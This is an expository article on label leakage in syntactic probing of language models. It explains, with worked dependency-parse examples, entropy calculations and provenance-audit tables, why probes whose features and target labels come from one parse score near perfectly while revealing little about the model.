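# Label leakage in probing experiments whose features and target labels come from the same dependency parse

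## How a parse can enter a probing experiment twice

Probing tests what information a language model carries in its internal activations. A researcher runs sentences through the model, records the activations, and trains a small classifier, the probe, to predict some property from them, such as whether a word is the subject of its sentence. If the probe does well on sentences that were not in its training data, that is some evidence that the activations carry the property. For grammatical properties, the correct answers usually come from a dependency parse, a tree that links the words of a sentence to one another. One form of label leakage occurs when the probe also receives features computed from that same tree. The probe can then score close to 100% whatever the model represents, because its input already contains the answers.

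In *The Grammar of Transformers*, Graichen, de-Dios-Flores and Boleda (2026) reviewed 337 articles, published up to the end of July 2025, on the syntactic abilities of Transformer language models. Of the 147 studies whose outcomes they coded and that used probes, alone or with other methods, 85% reported recovering syntactic information from the model. Graichen and colleagues concede that publication bias may account for part of that figure. The number of studies that probed bidirectional models, which read the context on both sides of a word, fell from 27 in 2022 to 11 in 2023, possibly because researchers had become more aware of probing's limits. Still, positive results are common enough that a high score inflated by leakage can pass without much scrutiny.

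### Hidden states and probes

A language model splits text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and passes them through a stack of layers. At each layer, every token has a vector called its hidden state, a list of 768 numbers in a small model such as BERT and several thousand in larger ones. Parses link whole words, so researchers who study syntax commonly average the hidden states of a word's tokens to get one vector per word.

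Belinkov (2021), in *Probing Classifiers*, gives the standard formal description of probing. A model *f* processes an input *x* and produces a hidden state at layer *l*. A probe *g* maps that hidden state to a property *z*, and a labelled dataset pairs each input with its correct *z*. The probe's score depends on *f*, *g* and the dataset, so attributing a high score to the model requires further argument.

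A probe that predicts syntax is a lot like a parser, a program that produces parses for practical use. According to *Do Syntactic Probes Probe Syntax?* (2021), the two differ mainly in the researcher's intent. Someone building a parser wants accurate parses and may use any input that helps, whereas a researcher training a probe wants to learn about the model and has no use for accurate predictions that come from other information.

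### A parse of one sentence

In a dependency parse, every word but one depends on another word, its head, and a relation label names the grammatical link between them. The remaining word, usually the main verb, is the root of the tree. Universal Dependencies (UD) is a widely used scheme for these parses, with one set of labels for many languages. *Seeing Syntax* (2024) gives the example of a sentence in which something chases a dog, where "dog" depends on "chases" with the label *obj*, for direct object.

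Here is the UD parse of a constructed example, "He sat on the chair":

| Word | Head | Relation label | Depth | Path label from the root |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| He | sat | nsubj | 1 | nsubj |
| sat | none | root | 0 | (empty) |
| on | chair | case | 2 | obl+case |
| the | chair | det | 2 | obl+det |
| chair | sat | obl | 1 | obl |

"He" is the subject (*nsubj*). "Chair" is an oblique (*obl*), a noun that attaches to the verb without being its subject or object. "The" is a determiner (*det*). UD treats the preposition "on" as a marker (*case*) that depends on its noun, the reverse of the school rule that a preposition governs its noun.

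A word's depth is the number of links between it and the root. Its path label joins the relation labels of those links, in order from the root down to the word. The path to "on" runs from "sat" to "chair" to "on", which gives obl+case. The last part of each path label is the word's own relation label, and the number of parts is the word's depth.

Features of this sort have a long history outside probing. *Top-down Tree Long Short-Term Memory Networks* (2015) describes a sentence by the paths from the root to its words, and points out that the full set of paths is enough to rebuild the tree. Those paths include the words along the way and the shape of the branching. Path labels leave these out, so they hold less information about the tree, though still a good deal.

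Human annotators make or correct a gold annotation. The English Web Treebank, which many probing studies use, has 16,622 sentences from online journals, blogs and informative websites. Diego-Simón, Chemla and colleagues (2025) report in *Probing Syntax in Large Language Models* that annotators parsed all of them by hand. For text that no treebank covers, researchers run an automatic parser and accept its mistakes. Labels produced by software are often called "silver" labels. Gold annotation is more accurate, but it doesn't prevent leakage, because a feature and a label can come from the same parse whether a human or a machine produced it.

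### The ordinary experiment

In the usual design, the parse supplies only the target labels, which are the values the probe should predict. The probe's input comes from the model.

In *Probing for Labeled Dependency Trees*, Müller-Eberstein, van der Goot and Plank (2022) treated relation prediction as a labelling task, which was possible because each word has exactly one incoming link. Their relation probe takes one word's hidden state and chooses among UD's 37 relation labels. It multiplies the hidden state by a single matrix to get a score for each label, then uses softmax to turn the scores into probabilities. Training changes only the matrix, not the language model. Using hidden states from the seventh layer of multilingual BERT, the probe chose the right label about 86% of the time on held-out sentences from the English Web Treebank.

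For the constructed sentence, such a probe would receive five vectors, one at a time, and should predict *nsubj*, *root*, *case*, *det* and *obl*. Some of its success may come from what it learned about particular words during training, which is a known difficulty, but the researcher uses the test sentence's tree only to score the predictions, not to prepare the vectors.

Other probes predict a different target but still take their features from the model and their labels from the parse. In a structural probe, the target is the number of links between two words in the tree; "He" and "on" are three links apart. *Probing LLMs for Syntactic Structure Beyond Universal Dependencies* (2026) uses this method, training a linear map at each layer so that the squared distance between two words' mapped vectors approximates their distance in the gold tree.

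### Parse features as probe input

Suppose a researcher suspects that the model keeps track of each word's path from the root. To test this, they compute path labels and give them to the probe, either alone or joined to the hidden states. The path label is then a proposed feature, a property that a person or program suggests as a predictor or an explanation. In *SAEScientist-Bench* (2026), for example, AI agents form hypotheses about what a model's internal features respond to, then test them by writing contrasting texts. An agent with access to a parser could easily propose a path label.

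If the target is the relation label and comes from the same parse as the feature, the feature already contains the target label. For example, the probe receives obl+case for "on" and must predict *case*, or receives obl+det for "the" and must predict *det*. Both the feature and the target are functions of one tree, the shared parse. Let *h* be a word's hidden state, *T* the parse, *t*(*T*) the target label and *u*(*T*) the proposed feature. An ordinary probe predicts *t*(*T*) from *h*, while the faulty one predicts it from *u*(*T*), either alone or together with *h*.

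Label leakage occurs when a predictor's input contains information about the target that comes from how the target was made. "Leakage" also commonly means overlap between training and test data. *Revisiting the Effects of Leakage on Dependency Parsing* (2022) measures this overlap by how many of a parser's test trees resemble trees from its training set. Memorising words is a separate problem, in which the probe learns, for example, that "the" is nearly always a determiner and repeats that answer without using anything the model computed from the sentence. Label leakage requires neither overlap nor memorised words, because the input for every test item, even a new one, contains information about its label.

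Parse features in the input leak the label only when the target is itself part of the parse tree. *Syntax-Enhanced Self-Attention-Based Semantic Role Labeling* (2019) joins the relation labels along the path between a verb and a candidate argument, much as the table does, and feeds the result to a network. The network predicts what role each phrase plays in the event, such as who acted or who was affected. The syntactic tree does not define those roles, so the path is only evidence about them.

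No published study seems to examine this exact failure in a language-model probe. The nearest case is a comparison by Dai, Sharoff and de Kamps (2023) in *GATology for Linguistics*. They trained a graph attention network, which passes information along the links of a graph, to predict relation labels in Chinese, Russian and German. The links in its graph and the labels it had to predict came from the same gold trees. They compared it with versions of BERT that received the words but no links. On the German *case* relation, the graph network reached an F1 score (a combined measure of precision and recall, at most 1) of 0.994, against 0.840 for a BERT they had fine-tuned for translation. It also did better than that BERT on most relations in each language.

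Dai and colleagues read the strongest results as a sign that the graph network has the better knowledge of these relations. That is hard to accept as it stands, because the graph network was given the links between words, while the other model had to infer them. The links alone narrow the choice of relation, since only some relations are possible for a word that depends on a noun and has no dependents of its own. But they don't fully determine it. Averaged over relations, the graph network's F1 never rose above 0.67, and it scored 0 on indirect objects in all three languages. A BERT that Dai and colleagues had fine-tuned on the treebank itself reached 0.986 on German *case* without being given any links. The leakage is therefore partial, whereas the links would have fully determined a path label. It also occurs in a network that was itself the object of study.

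### Several targets from one tree

Strictly, only the arrangement just described, with parse features in the probe's input, is input leakage. An experiment can also use a parse twice without putting parse features in the input. The scores can then be correct, and the mistake is in how someone counts or interprets them.

A parse can enter a probing experiment twice when several target labels are derived from it. In *Geometrically Disentangling Concept Learning from the Language Modeling Loss*, Wang, Mallinar and colleagues (2026) trained linear probes on two sizes of the language model Pythia at 19 points during its training. Three of their twelve tasks use the dependency links in the English Web Treebank: the relation label (30 classes), the word's depth in the tree (12 classes), and the direction and length of the link to its head (9 classes). The probes receive only activations, so no label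 leaks into the input.

The three targets are nevertheless related. The root of a sentence has the relation label *root*, has depth 0, and falls in a length class reserved for roots, so a probe that can identify roots gains on all three tasks. A single annotation error can also affect more than one target. In another constructed sentence, "He saw the man with the telescope", suppose the writer meant "telescope" to go with "saw" but the annotator attaches it to "man". Its relation label changes from *obl* to *nmod* (a noun that modifies another noun), its depth changes from 1 to 2, and both words beneath it move down a level. Three good scores on such targets are therefore weaker evidence than three good scores on unrelated ones. A correlation between the outputs of a depth probe and a relation probe would also mean little, since depth and relation are already correlated in the treebank.

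How much this matters depends on the claim. Wang and colleagues measured how strongly the model's training signal concentrates on the directions that encode a property, and tested whether that measure peaks before the probe improves fastest. It did for 11 of the 12 tasks in the smaller model and 9 of the 12 in the larger. Without the three tasks that come from the tree's links, the count is 8 of 9 in both models, so the pattern does not depend on those tasks. Using several targets also raises no difficulty when they are not counted as independent findings. Müller-Eberstein and colleagues, for example, predict distances and relation labels with separate matrices, then assemble the two into a single tree and score that tree against the gold one.

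### One annotation as hypothesis and as score

The parse may also supply a hypothesis about a component of the model and then serve as the standard for judging that hypothesis. Much of this work concerns attention heads, the components of a Transformer that determine how much each word draws on each of the others. (They are unrelated to the head of a word in a parse.) For example, a researcher might notice that one attention head links verbs to their subjects and call it a subject head.

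*Sudden Drops in the Loss* (2023) turns this into a procedure. For every relation, it compares each attention head's strongest links with silver labels and keeps the head that agrees best. It then uses the chosen heads to compute an overall accuracy across relations. *Language Models Grow Less Humanlike beyond Phase Transition* (2025) adapts the procedure to models that read only from left to right. The attention weights come from the model alone, so this is not input leakage, but the same parse supplies the labels for both selecting and scoring the heads. A standard BERT has 144 attention heads, and for a rare relation the best head's score will be partly due to chance. If the selection and the scoring use the same sentences, this chance agreement inflates the final accuracy.

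Scoring the chosen heads on fresh sentences removes any advantage they gained by chance during selection, but the annotation scheme's conventions, such as making "on" a dependent of "chair", still shape both the hypothesis and the test. Agreement with the scheme also doesn't show whether the model uses the head. *Do Syntax Heads Influence Model Behavior?* (2026) tested this by intervening on heads that specialise in syntactic relations. These interventions affected the model's syntactic predictions more than interventions on random heads did, but only on one of two measures. The paper also warns against equating a head's specialisation with a specialised syntactic computation.

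A milder version of the problem arises when researchers try to explain a probe's mistakes. Diego-Simón and colleagues asked which properties of a link predict whether a structural probe will recover it. The candidates included the link's length in words and the depth of its head, both of which they took from the gold tree that also decided whether the probe was right. An annotation error could therefore produce a spurious effect. If an annotator attaches a word to something too far away and the probe does not, the probe is marked wrong, and the length of the faulty link seems to explain why. To test the probe on sentences without annotation errors, the researchers also generated 80,000 sentences from small grammars, so that the correct structure was known in advance. Accuracy still fell as links grew longer or deeper, and a distance of three words between subject and verb was enough to lower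 it by 0.4 on a scale from 0 to 1.

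## Why the score is near perfect and says little about the model

Features computed from the shared parse determine the target label completely or almost completely, even without the language model. Information theory gives a measure of the remaining uncertainty about the label, and therefore of how much the model could add.

### What is left for the hidden states to add

Write *Y* for a word's target label and *Z* for its proposed feature. Both are functions of the shared parse *T*, so *Y* = *t*(*T*) and *Z* = *u*(*T*). The entropy of *Y* measures, in bits, how uncertain someone is about the label before they see any input:

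*H*(*Y*) = −Σ *p*(*y*) log₂ *p*(*y*)

A fair coin toss has an entropy of 1 bit, and a label that never varies has an entropy of 0. The conditional entropy *H*(*Y*|*Z*) is the average uncertainty that remains once someone knows the feature:

*H*(*Y*|*Z*) = Σ *p*(*z*) *H*(*Y*|*Z* = *z*)

Suppose a rule *r* recovers the label from the feature, so that *Y* = *r*(*Z*). For path labels, the rule returns the last part, or *root* if the path label is empty. Each value of *Z* then has exactly one possible label, with probability 1. Since log 1 = 0, every term in the sum is 0, and *H*(*Y*|*Z*) = 0.

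Next, give the probe the hidden state *h* as well. On average, extra information cannot make anyone more uncertain, and the entropy of a label cannot be negative, so:

0 ≤ *H*(*Y*|*Z*, *h*) ≤ *H*(*Y*|*Z*) = 0

The information that the hidden state *h* adds to the feature *Z* is *H*(*Y*|*Z*) − *H*(*Y*|*Z*, *h*), which is 0. This is true for any *h*, whether it comes from a large language model, a model with random weights, or a random number generator.

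In the constructed sentence "He sat on the chair", the five words have five different relation labels. The label of a randomly chosen word therefore has log₂ 5, or about 2.32 bits, of uncertainty, and the path label removes all of it. For a real English treebank, *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure* (Pimentel, Valvoda et al., 2020) estimated the entropy of relation labels at 4.48 bits. About 0.45 bits remained when a probe received the multilingual BERT vectors of a word and its head, whereas a path label from the same trees would leave none.

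A probe can still fall a little short of 100% because it has to learn the rule from examples. If the researcher treats every complete path label as a separate category, the probe cannot use a path label that never occurred in training. Encoding the last part of the label as a separate input feature solves this. Pimentel and colleagues show that a probe's loss equals the true conditional entropy plus a penalty for how far its predictions are from the true probabilities. Hidden states can reduce that penalty, for example by helping with unfamiliar path labels. Adding them may therefore slightly improve the score in a leaky experiment, even though the feature already determines the label.

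### Degrees of dependence

Not every parse feature fully determines the label. The table lists five combinations of feature and target, from the most tightly linked to the least, using the same constructed sentence.

| Dependence | Proposed feature | Target | Example | What the feature leaves open |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Identity | Path length to the root | Depth | "on": 2 and 2 | Nothing |
| Composition | Path label | Relation label | "on": obl+case and *case* | Nothing |
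| Arithmetic | Depth of the head | Depth | "on": 1 and 2 | Nothing |
| Annotation rule | Has a *case* dependent | Is *obl* or *nmod* | "chair": yes and yes | The exceptions to the rule |
| Statistical association | Comes before its head | Is *case* | "on": yes and yes | A good deal |

The simplest fault is using the same quantity as both feature and target, which is easy to miss when the two have different names. For example, a word's depth in the parse is the length of its path to the root, which is also the distance a structural probe should predict between the word and the root.

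With composition, the label is part of the feature. Path labels are one example, and enhanced relation names are another. Universal Dependencies' *Enhanced Dependencies in UD v2* describes an annotation layer that adds the preposition or grammatical case to the names of certain relations, including *obl* and *nmod*, so the relation of "chair" becomes something like obl:on. A researcher might propose these names as a feature because they hint at the meaning of the phrase. If the target is the plain relation label, the probe only has to ignore everything after the colon.

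The arithmetic case is less obvious because the feature belongs to a different word. "On" depends on "chair", which has depth 1, so "on" has depth 2. Only the root, which has no head, needs separate treatment. Several features can also determine a target together even if none does alone. The distance between two words equals the sum of their depths minus twice the depth of the deepest word on both of their paths from the root. For "He" and "on", that word is "sat", at depth 0, so the distance is 1 + 2 − 0 = 3.

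Annotation rules make one part of the tree a good predictor of another. Under Universal Dependencies' *case* guideline, a noun with a preposition as its dependent is usually *obl* if it attaches to a verb or other predicate, and *nmod* if it attaches to another noun. Some nouns have a *case* dependent but neither of these labels. In "Sue is in shape", for example, "shape" is the root of the sentence. Hebrew can also mark a direct object with a separate word that UD labels *case*. Other nouns are *obl* without a *case* dependent, such as "night" in "Last night, I swam in the pool", an example from UD's *obl* guideline. In Russian, a noun's ending can express the meaning of "with", so the noun is *obl* but has no *case* dependent.

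Much of this regularity comes from the annotation scheme rather than the sentences. UD's predecessor, Stanford Dependencies, placed the preposition between the verb and the noun. Under that convention, "chair" would lose its *case* dependent and the proposed feature would disappear, but the sentence and the language model's hidden states would not change.

The type of head distinguishes *obl* from *nmod*, but the presence of a *case* dependent does not. In "we prefer lilies to daisies", "daisies" has the *case* dependent "to" and is *obl* because it depends on a verb. In "a preference for lilies", "lilies" has the *case* dependent "for" but is *nmod* because it depends on a noun. A probe that receives both features therefore has most of the information needed to predict the relation of such nouns, even if neither feature looked like a leak when the researcher considered it separately.

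Statistical associations don't follow from such a rule. According to Universal Dependencies' *Treebank Statistics*, 17,531 words in the English GUM treebank, or 9% of the total, have the label *case*, and 96% of them come before their heads. This order is a regularity of English that UD doesn't require. In Finnish, "kanssa" ("with") follows its noun and still has the label *case*. Position before the head is also a weak guide to the label, since "He" and "the" come before their heads too.

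### An annotation rule in numbers

A hypothetical example shows how much a rule with exceptions can inflate a score. It has 100 nouns, and a noun is labeled positive if its relation is *obl* or *nmod*.

| | Positive | Negative | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Has a *case* dependent | 48 | 2 | 50 |
| Has no *case* dependent | 2 | 48 | 50 |
| Total | 50 | 50 | 100 |

Half the nouns are positive, so *H*(*Y*) is 1 bit. A classifier that answers "positive" whenever it finds a *case* dependent is right 96 times out of 100. Whichever group a noun belongs to, there is a 4% chance that the usual answer is wrong, and the remaining uncertainty is:

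*H*(*Y*|*Z*) = −0.04 log₂ 0.04 − 0.96 log₂ 0.96 ≈ 0.24 bits

The feature supplies about 0.76 of the label's 1 bit, so no language model can add more than the other 0.24. Suppose one model's hidden states resolve all four exceptions and another's are noise. A probe that makes the best use of its input will score 100% with the first model and 96% with the second. Without the parse feature, it would score 50% with the noise and possibly close to 100% with the good model. The feature therefore reduces the gap between the two models from up to 50 points to 4, and most readers would take the noise model's 96% as a success.

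### Errors that the feature and the label share

The calculations so far apply equally to gold annotation and automatic parses. An automatic parser raises the score further because the feature and the label contain the same parsing mistakes.

Suppose a yes-or-no property is true of half the words in a text, and a parser identifies it correctly 90% of the time, with errors equally common on positives and negatives. If a researcher takes both the feature and the label from this parser, the two agree every time, including the 10% of cases in which both are wrong. If the label instead comes from a second parser that is also right 90% of the time, and whose errors are independent of the first parser's, both are right in 0.9 × 0.9 = 81% of cases and both are wrong in 0.1 × 0.1 = 1%. Because the property has only two values, the parsers also agree when both are wrong, so the feature and the label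 agree 82% of the time.

| Source of the feature | Source of the label | Agreement | Uncertainty left in the label |
|---|---|---|---|
| Parser A | Parser A | 100% | 0 bits |
| Parser A | Correct annotation | 90% | 0.47 bits |
| Parser A | Parser B, independent errors | 82% | 0.68 bits |

The parsers are equally accurate in the first and last rows, so the 18-point difference comes entirely from sharing a parse. Real parsers are unlikely to make fully independent errors, since many learn from the same treebanks and the same sentences are hard for all of them. If both parsers are wrong on the same 5% of cases, instead of the 1% expected with independent errors, they agree 90% of the time. A second parser therefore weakens the dependence only to the extent that it makes different mistakes.

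The same holds for the 100 nouns. If one parser supplies both the *case* links and the relations, and its output follows the annotation rule as often as correct trees do, the feature still predicts the label 96% of the time. If the links and relations instead each had a 10% error rate, with independent errors, agreement would fall to 0.96 × 0.82 + 0.04 × 0.18, or about 79%.

Shared errors can also count against a model that has the grammar right. Suppose a parser wrongly attaches "telescope" to "man", as the annotator did in the earlier example. The silver label is then *nmod* and the path label is obj+nmod. A probe that uses the path label reproduces the mistake and is scored as correct. If the model's hidden states reflect what the writer meant, a probe that uses only those states will predict *obl*, and the researcher will count this as an error.

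### Held-out sentences and linear probes

A researcher can test a probe on held-out sentences to find out whether it has memorised its training data, but this doesn't detect label leakage, because the researcher has to compute path labels for those sentences too.

Testing on another genre or language does not expose the fault either, because the last part of a UD path label is the word's relation label in Finnish just as it is in English. By contrast, when Müller-Eberstein and colleagues trained a full parser on one language and tested it on others, the average share of words given both the right head and the right relation fell from 88% to 35%. A probe with leaked labels would show hardly any drop, and a researcher could mistake that for evidence that the model represents grammar in the same way across languages.

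Restricting the probe to a linear function is meant to stop it from working out the property itself. This is a reasonable precaution when the input is a hidden state, though Belinkov reports that some researchers recommend linear probes and others the most powerful probe available. The restriction doesn't help in the leaky experiment, because the probe needs almost no computation to recover the label. A linear classifier can give each path label a large weight for its final relation. Linear regression recovers depth from the head's depth with a slope of 1 and an intercept of 1, and the rule about *case* dependents needs a single weight. Some researchers measure a probe's complexity along with its accuracy and favour results that are both simple and accurate, so they would rate the result from a leaked label very highly.

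### The argument from invariance

The reason for discounting the score can be put as a short argument:

1. A result is evidence about a model only if a relevantly different model would probably have produced a different result.
2. If a rule recovers the target label from the proposed feature, the score stays near 100% whichever model supplies the hidden states.
3. So the score is not evidence about what the model represents.

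The first premise is that a result is not evidence for or against a hypothesis if it is equally likely whether the hypothesis is true or false. Suppose a researcher thinks a model is as likely to encode relation labels as not, and then sees a score of 99%. If that score was just as likely either way, the odds should remain even.

Probing research relies on this premise when it compares trained models with random ones. In *What do you learn from context?*, Tenney, Xia and colleagues (2019) probed ELMo, a language model built from recurrent networks, and then replaced all its weights above the word-level layer with random matrices. The random version still did better than the word-level vectors alone, because even a random network mixes in some information from nearby words. Across their tasks, though, the learned weights accounted for over 70% of the full model's improvement over those vectors.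 The difference between the trained and random models justifies crediting training, and in the leaky experiment that difference would be close to zero.

The second premise follows from the derivation. Observing that scores don't change would not be enough to establish it, since two models may get the same score because both encode the property. Ray Choudhury and colleagues (2022) investigated such a case in *Can Edge Probing Tests Reveal Linguistic Knowledge in QA Models?* Scores on a family of syntactic and semantic probing tests barely changed when researchers fine-tuned a model to answer questions, even when the training forced the model to learn false correlations. Some earlier papers had concluded that fine-tuning leaves a model's linguistic knowledge unchanged, but Ray Choudhury and colleagues found that the probes were exploiting spurious correlations in the test datasets. When they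 corrected for that bias, the scores improved as expected. Those probes did not receive parse labels, but they too could succeed without relying on the model, so their scores barely changed when the model did.

The argument is weaker when the target labels depend less on the features. With the 100 nouns, the score can vary between 96% and 100%, so a score of 99% is some evidence about the model, provided the reader knows that the feature alone gives 96%. If the probe receives only the path labels and no hidden states, the score is no evidence about a language model, because the experiment didn't use one.

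### Does the argument rule out all syntactic probing?

Every syntactic probe takes its labels from a parse, but this causes leakage only when the parse also supplies part of the input. An ordinary probe's input contains only hidden states, and its score depends on which ones it gets. When Müller-Eberstein and colleagues compared the layers of multilingual BERT, relations were easiest to recover around layer 7, and the shape of the tree around layer 6. With path labels in the input, the relation scores would have been nearly the same at every layer. Taking labels from a parse does limit what a probe can show about any model, since a good score means that the hidden states make UD's labels predictable, and UD is one scheme among several.

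Edge probing is a harder case. This widely used design does put part of the gold parse into the probe's input. In the version by Tenney and colleagues, the researcher marks one or two spans in a sentence and asks for a label. For dependencies, the spans are a word and its head, both taken from the English Web Treebank, and the probe must name the relation. In "Atmosphere is always fun", it receives the vectors for "Atmosphere" and "fun" and should answer *nsubj*. The probe combines the vectors within each span, joins the results, and passes them to a small two-layer network. It can use the rest of the sentence only through what the model has encoded in those vectors.

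The leakage here is partial, as it was for the graph network that Dai and colleagues trained. In the constructed sentence "The dog chased the cat", both "dog" and "cat" depend on "chased", so the pairing alone is not enough to identify the subject. The scores confirm that the model can still affect the result. In each row below, the word-level score comes from vectors that ignore the surrounding sentence, and the full score comes from the whole model.

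| Model | Word-level F1 | Full F1 | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| CoVe | 75.0 | 83.6 | 8.6 |
| ELMo | 80.4 | 93.9 | 13.5 |
| GPT | 77.7 | 94.1 | 16.4 |
| BERT-base | 80.1 | 95.1 | 15.0 |

Both scores in a row use the same gold pairs, so the pairs cannot explain the difference between the scores. They may well explain part of the word-level score, so a figure like 95.1 means little without the 80.1 for comparison. Estimates by Pimentel and colleagues, who also gave their probes the gold head, are consistent with this. For English, the identities of the two words left about 1.35 of the 4.48 bits of uncertainty unresolved, compared with 0.45 for BERT's vectors.

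Edge probing can't show that the model finds the head, because the researcher has already supplied it. Tenney and colleagues warn that their scores are not comparable with those of systems that must also find the words to label. The amount of leakage also depends on the target. If the probe were given the positions of the two words as well and had to predict the direction and length of the link between them, the gold pair would determine the answer and the label would leak completely.

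### The objection from information theory

The most serious challenge comes from Pimentel and colleagues, whose argument seems to show that ordinary probing is invariant too. They treat probing as an attempt to estimate mutual information, the reduction in uncertainty about the label that comes from knowing the hidden states. The reasoning runs as follows:

1. A model computes its hidden states from the sentence, and processing cannot create information about the label. So the hidden states contain no more of it than the sentence does.
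2. Different words in different contexts almost never receive exactly the same vector. Someone with unlimited computing power could therefore work backwards from the hidden states to the sentence.
3. The sentence then contains no more information about the label than the hidden states do. The two amounts are equal.

This holds for any model that gives every input a distinct vector. Pimentel and colleagues note that random vectors would almost certainly meet this condition. So if evidence about a model must change when the model changes, mutual information provides none, whether or not the probe has parse features. On this view, path labels are just another function of the sentence, like the hidden states.

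The argument is valid, but it concerns a probe with unlimited power and data. Researchers report scores from limited probes trained on limited data, and those scores do change with the model. In theory, BERT's vectors contain at least as much information as vectors that ignore context. Yet when Pimentel and colleagues probed for parts of speech, BERT outperformed one such set of vectors in only five of eleven languages. They attribute this to the difficulty of learning the necessary functions from a finite training set, and recommend that researchers study how easily a probe can extract a property.

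In *Conditional Probing and Usable Information*, Hewitt uses that idea to defend probing, with the slogan that "a system knows exactly what it makes easier to predict". He imagines boxes that receive hard logic problems. One returns a unique serial number that identifies each problem, so in principle the number contains all the information about the solution, but it doesn't help anyone find it. Another returns the solution in an unknown two-word code, which anyone can read once they work out which word stands for "true". Mutual information does not distinguish between the boxes. Hewitt prefers a measure of usable information, which counts only what a chosen class of probes, such as linear ones, can extract. By that measure, a model can make more information usable by processing a sentence, and models can differ in how much.

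Usable information restores the difference between the two experiments. In an ordinary probing experiment, replacing the model changes the usable information, even though the mutual information may not change. In the leaky experiment, a linear probe can already recover the whole label from the feature, so no usable information remains for any model to add. An automatic parser analysed the sentence, and the path label stores the result. With gold annotation, the comparison between path labels and hidden states is weaker still, because an annotator who decides what "with the telescope" goes with may rely on knowledge of the writer's meaning that is not in the sentence. The path label then contains information about the target that no model could have computed from the words.

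Hewitt's position has two drawbacks. It makes what counts as a model's knowledge depend on which probes the researcher allows, so a failed probe never proves that the knowledge is absent. It also sets aside whether the model uses the information in its own predictions. Someone who rejects usable information for these reasons should also doubt ordinary probing results, and would still have no reason to trust the leaky result.

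### Legitimate uses of parse features

Predicting one part of a parse from another is a valid experiment if the conclusion is about the annotation. A treebank designer may want to know how much two layers of a scheme repeat each other. In the constructed example, the *case* links supply 0.76 of the 1 bit needed to separate *obl* and *nmod* from other relations, so that distinction is about three-quarters redundant given the links. The invariance that makes the score useless as evidence about a model doesn't matter here, because the question is about the annotation. Pimentel and colleagues similarly say that their idealised probes can yield insights about language but not about the representations.

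Some of the four nouns that break the rule in the constructed table may occur in ordinary constructions such as "last night", and others may be annotation errors. A classifier that uses only parse features would give annotators a short list of these exceptions to check.

Parse features can also be useful for grouping a probe's results, even if the probe never receives them as input. Tenney and colleagues grouped their dependency scores by the number of words between each word and its gold head. ELMo's F1 was only 7 points lower for pairs with eight words between them than for adjacent pairs. The random version, and simpler networks that saw only one or two neighbouring words on each side, did well on nearby pairs, but their scores fell rapidly as the distance grew.

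## Checking where features and labels come from before training a probe

Label leakage comes from how the features and labels are computed, so a researcher can check for it before running a language model. The researcher first traces every feature and label to its source, then measures how well the features predict the label without any hidden states. This order is best because a researcher who relies only on the measurements can miss a leak that is obvious from the code, or suspect a harmless feature.

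### Tracing features and labels to their sources

For each feature and label, write down the tool that produced it, the tool's version, and the annotation columns it uses. Universal Dependencies treebanks store a parse as a table with one row per word. The columns that matter here are ID, the word's position in the sentence; HEAD, the position of its head; and DEPREL, its relation label. This is the list for a constructed experiment that takes all its annotation from one automatic parser:

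| Item | Tool | What it uses |
|---|---|---|
| Target: relation label | Parser P, version 1.2 | The word's DEPREL |
| Path label | Script run on P's output | HEAD and DEPREL of every word on the path |
| Has a *case* dependent | Script run on P's output | HEAD and DEPREL of the other words |
| Distance to head, in words | Script run on P's output | The word's ID and HEAD |
| Hidden state | Language model, layer 7 | The sentence |

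The next step is to draw the list as a graph, with an arrow from each source to whatever was computed from it. In this experiment, arrows run from the sentence to the language model and the parser, from the parser to HEAD and DEPREL, and from there to the three features and the target. The last step is to follow the arrows backwards from each feature and from the target, and to flag the pair if both routes lead to a source that already contains a decision about the grammar, as a parse does. Sharing the sentence doesn't count, because every route leads back to it, including the one from the hidden state.

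The check flags all three features. It flags distance because the script uses HEAD to find which word to count to, even though counting words requires no grammar. A word's distance from the start of the sentence would pass, since computing it doesn't require a tree.

Features and labels sometimes share a source that the column names don't show. Annotators often correct a parser's draft, so a gold label and a feature from that parser may come from the same draft. A second parser may have been trained on the treebank that supplies the test labels. Tracing each file at least one step further back than its name suggests is therefore worthwhile.

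For each flagged pair, the experimenter can try to write a rule that recomputes the label from the feature, and run it on every row. The result shows where the pair falls on the scale from identity to statistical association. For path labels, the rule takes one line of code. For the *case* feature, the best available rule has exceptions, and for distance there is no useful rule.

If the feature code is long, a quicker way to find direct copying is to replace one word's target label with a dummy value, recompute the features, and check which ones change. In "He sat on the chair", replacing the label of "on" changes its path label from obl+case to obl+dummy, while its distance to "chair" stays at 2. A feature that changes has used the label, but an unchanged feature may still depend on it. For example, "chair" keeps its *case* dependent when its own label is replaced, but UD's conventions link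 that dependent to *obl* and *nmod*.

### Numerical checks without a language model

The table below has twelve nouns from six constructed sentences. The target is each noun's relation label, which is *obj* for four nouns, *obl* for four and *nmod* for four. The first three sentences are for training and the last three for testing.

| Sentence | Noun | Path label | Has *case* | Distance | Target |
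|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| She left the keys on the table. | keys | obj | no | 2 | *obj* |
| | table | obl | yes | 5 | *obl* |
| He painted the roof of the barn. | roof | obj | no | 2 | *obj* |
| | barn | obj+nmod | yes | 3 | *nmod* |
| He arrived the day of the storm. | day | obl | no | 2 | *obl* |
| | storm | obl+nmod | yes | 3 | *nmod* |
| I poured the milk into the tea. | milk | obj | no | 2 | *obj* |
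| | tea | obl | yes | 5 | *obl* |
| He read a book about trains. | book | obj | no | 2 | *obj* |
| | trains | obj+nmod | yes | 2 | *nmod* |
| They tried to wait at the door of the bank. | door | xcomp+obl | yes | 3 | *obl* |
| | bank | xcomp+obl+nmod | yes | 3 | *nmod* |

Single-feature held-out accuracy is the accuracy, on held-out data, of a classifier that sees only one feature. The classifier looks up the feature's value and predicts the label that was most common for that value in the training sentences. A value that never occurred in training counts as an error. Guessing would get 33%.

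The separation rate is the share of rows whose feature value occurs with only one label. Galal (2026), in *Provenance, Not Behaviour*, used it to audit a dataset of network traffic, along with single-column accuracy and normalised mutual information. Mutual information is the reduction in uncertainty from the previous section, *I* = *H*(*Y*) − *H*(*Y*|*Z*). A common way to normalise it is to divide by the average entropy of the feature and the label:

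NMI = 2*I* / (*H*(*Y*) + *H*(*Z*))

Normalized mutual information (NMI) is 0 if the feature gives no information about the label, and 1 if each determines the other. The separation rate and NMI below use all twelve nouns, and the last row adds the noun's spelling for comparison.

| Feature | Held-out accuracy | Separation rate | NMI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Path label, whole | 67% | 100% | 0.80 |
| Path label, last part only | 100% | 100% | 1.00 |
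| Has a *case* dependent | 67% | 0% | 0.55 |
| Distance to head | 67% | 17% | 0.45 |
| The word itself | 0% | 100% | 0.61 |

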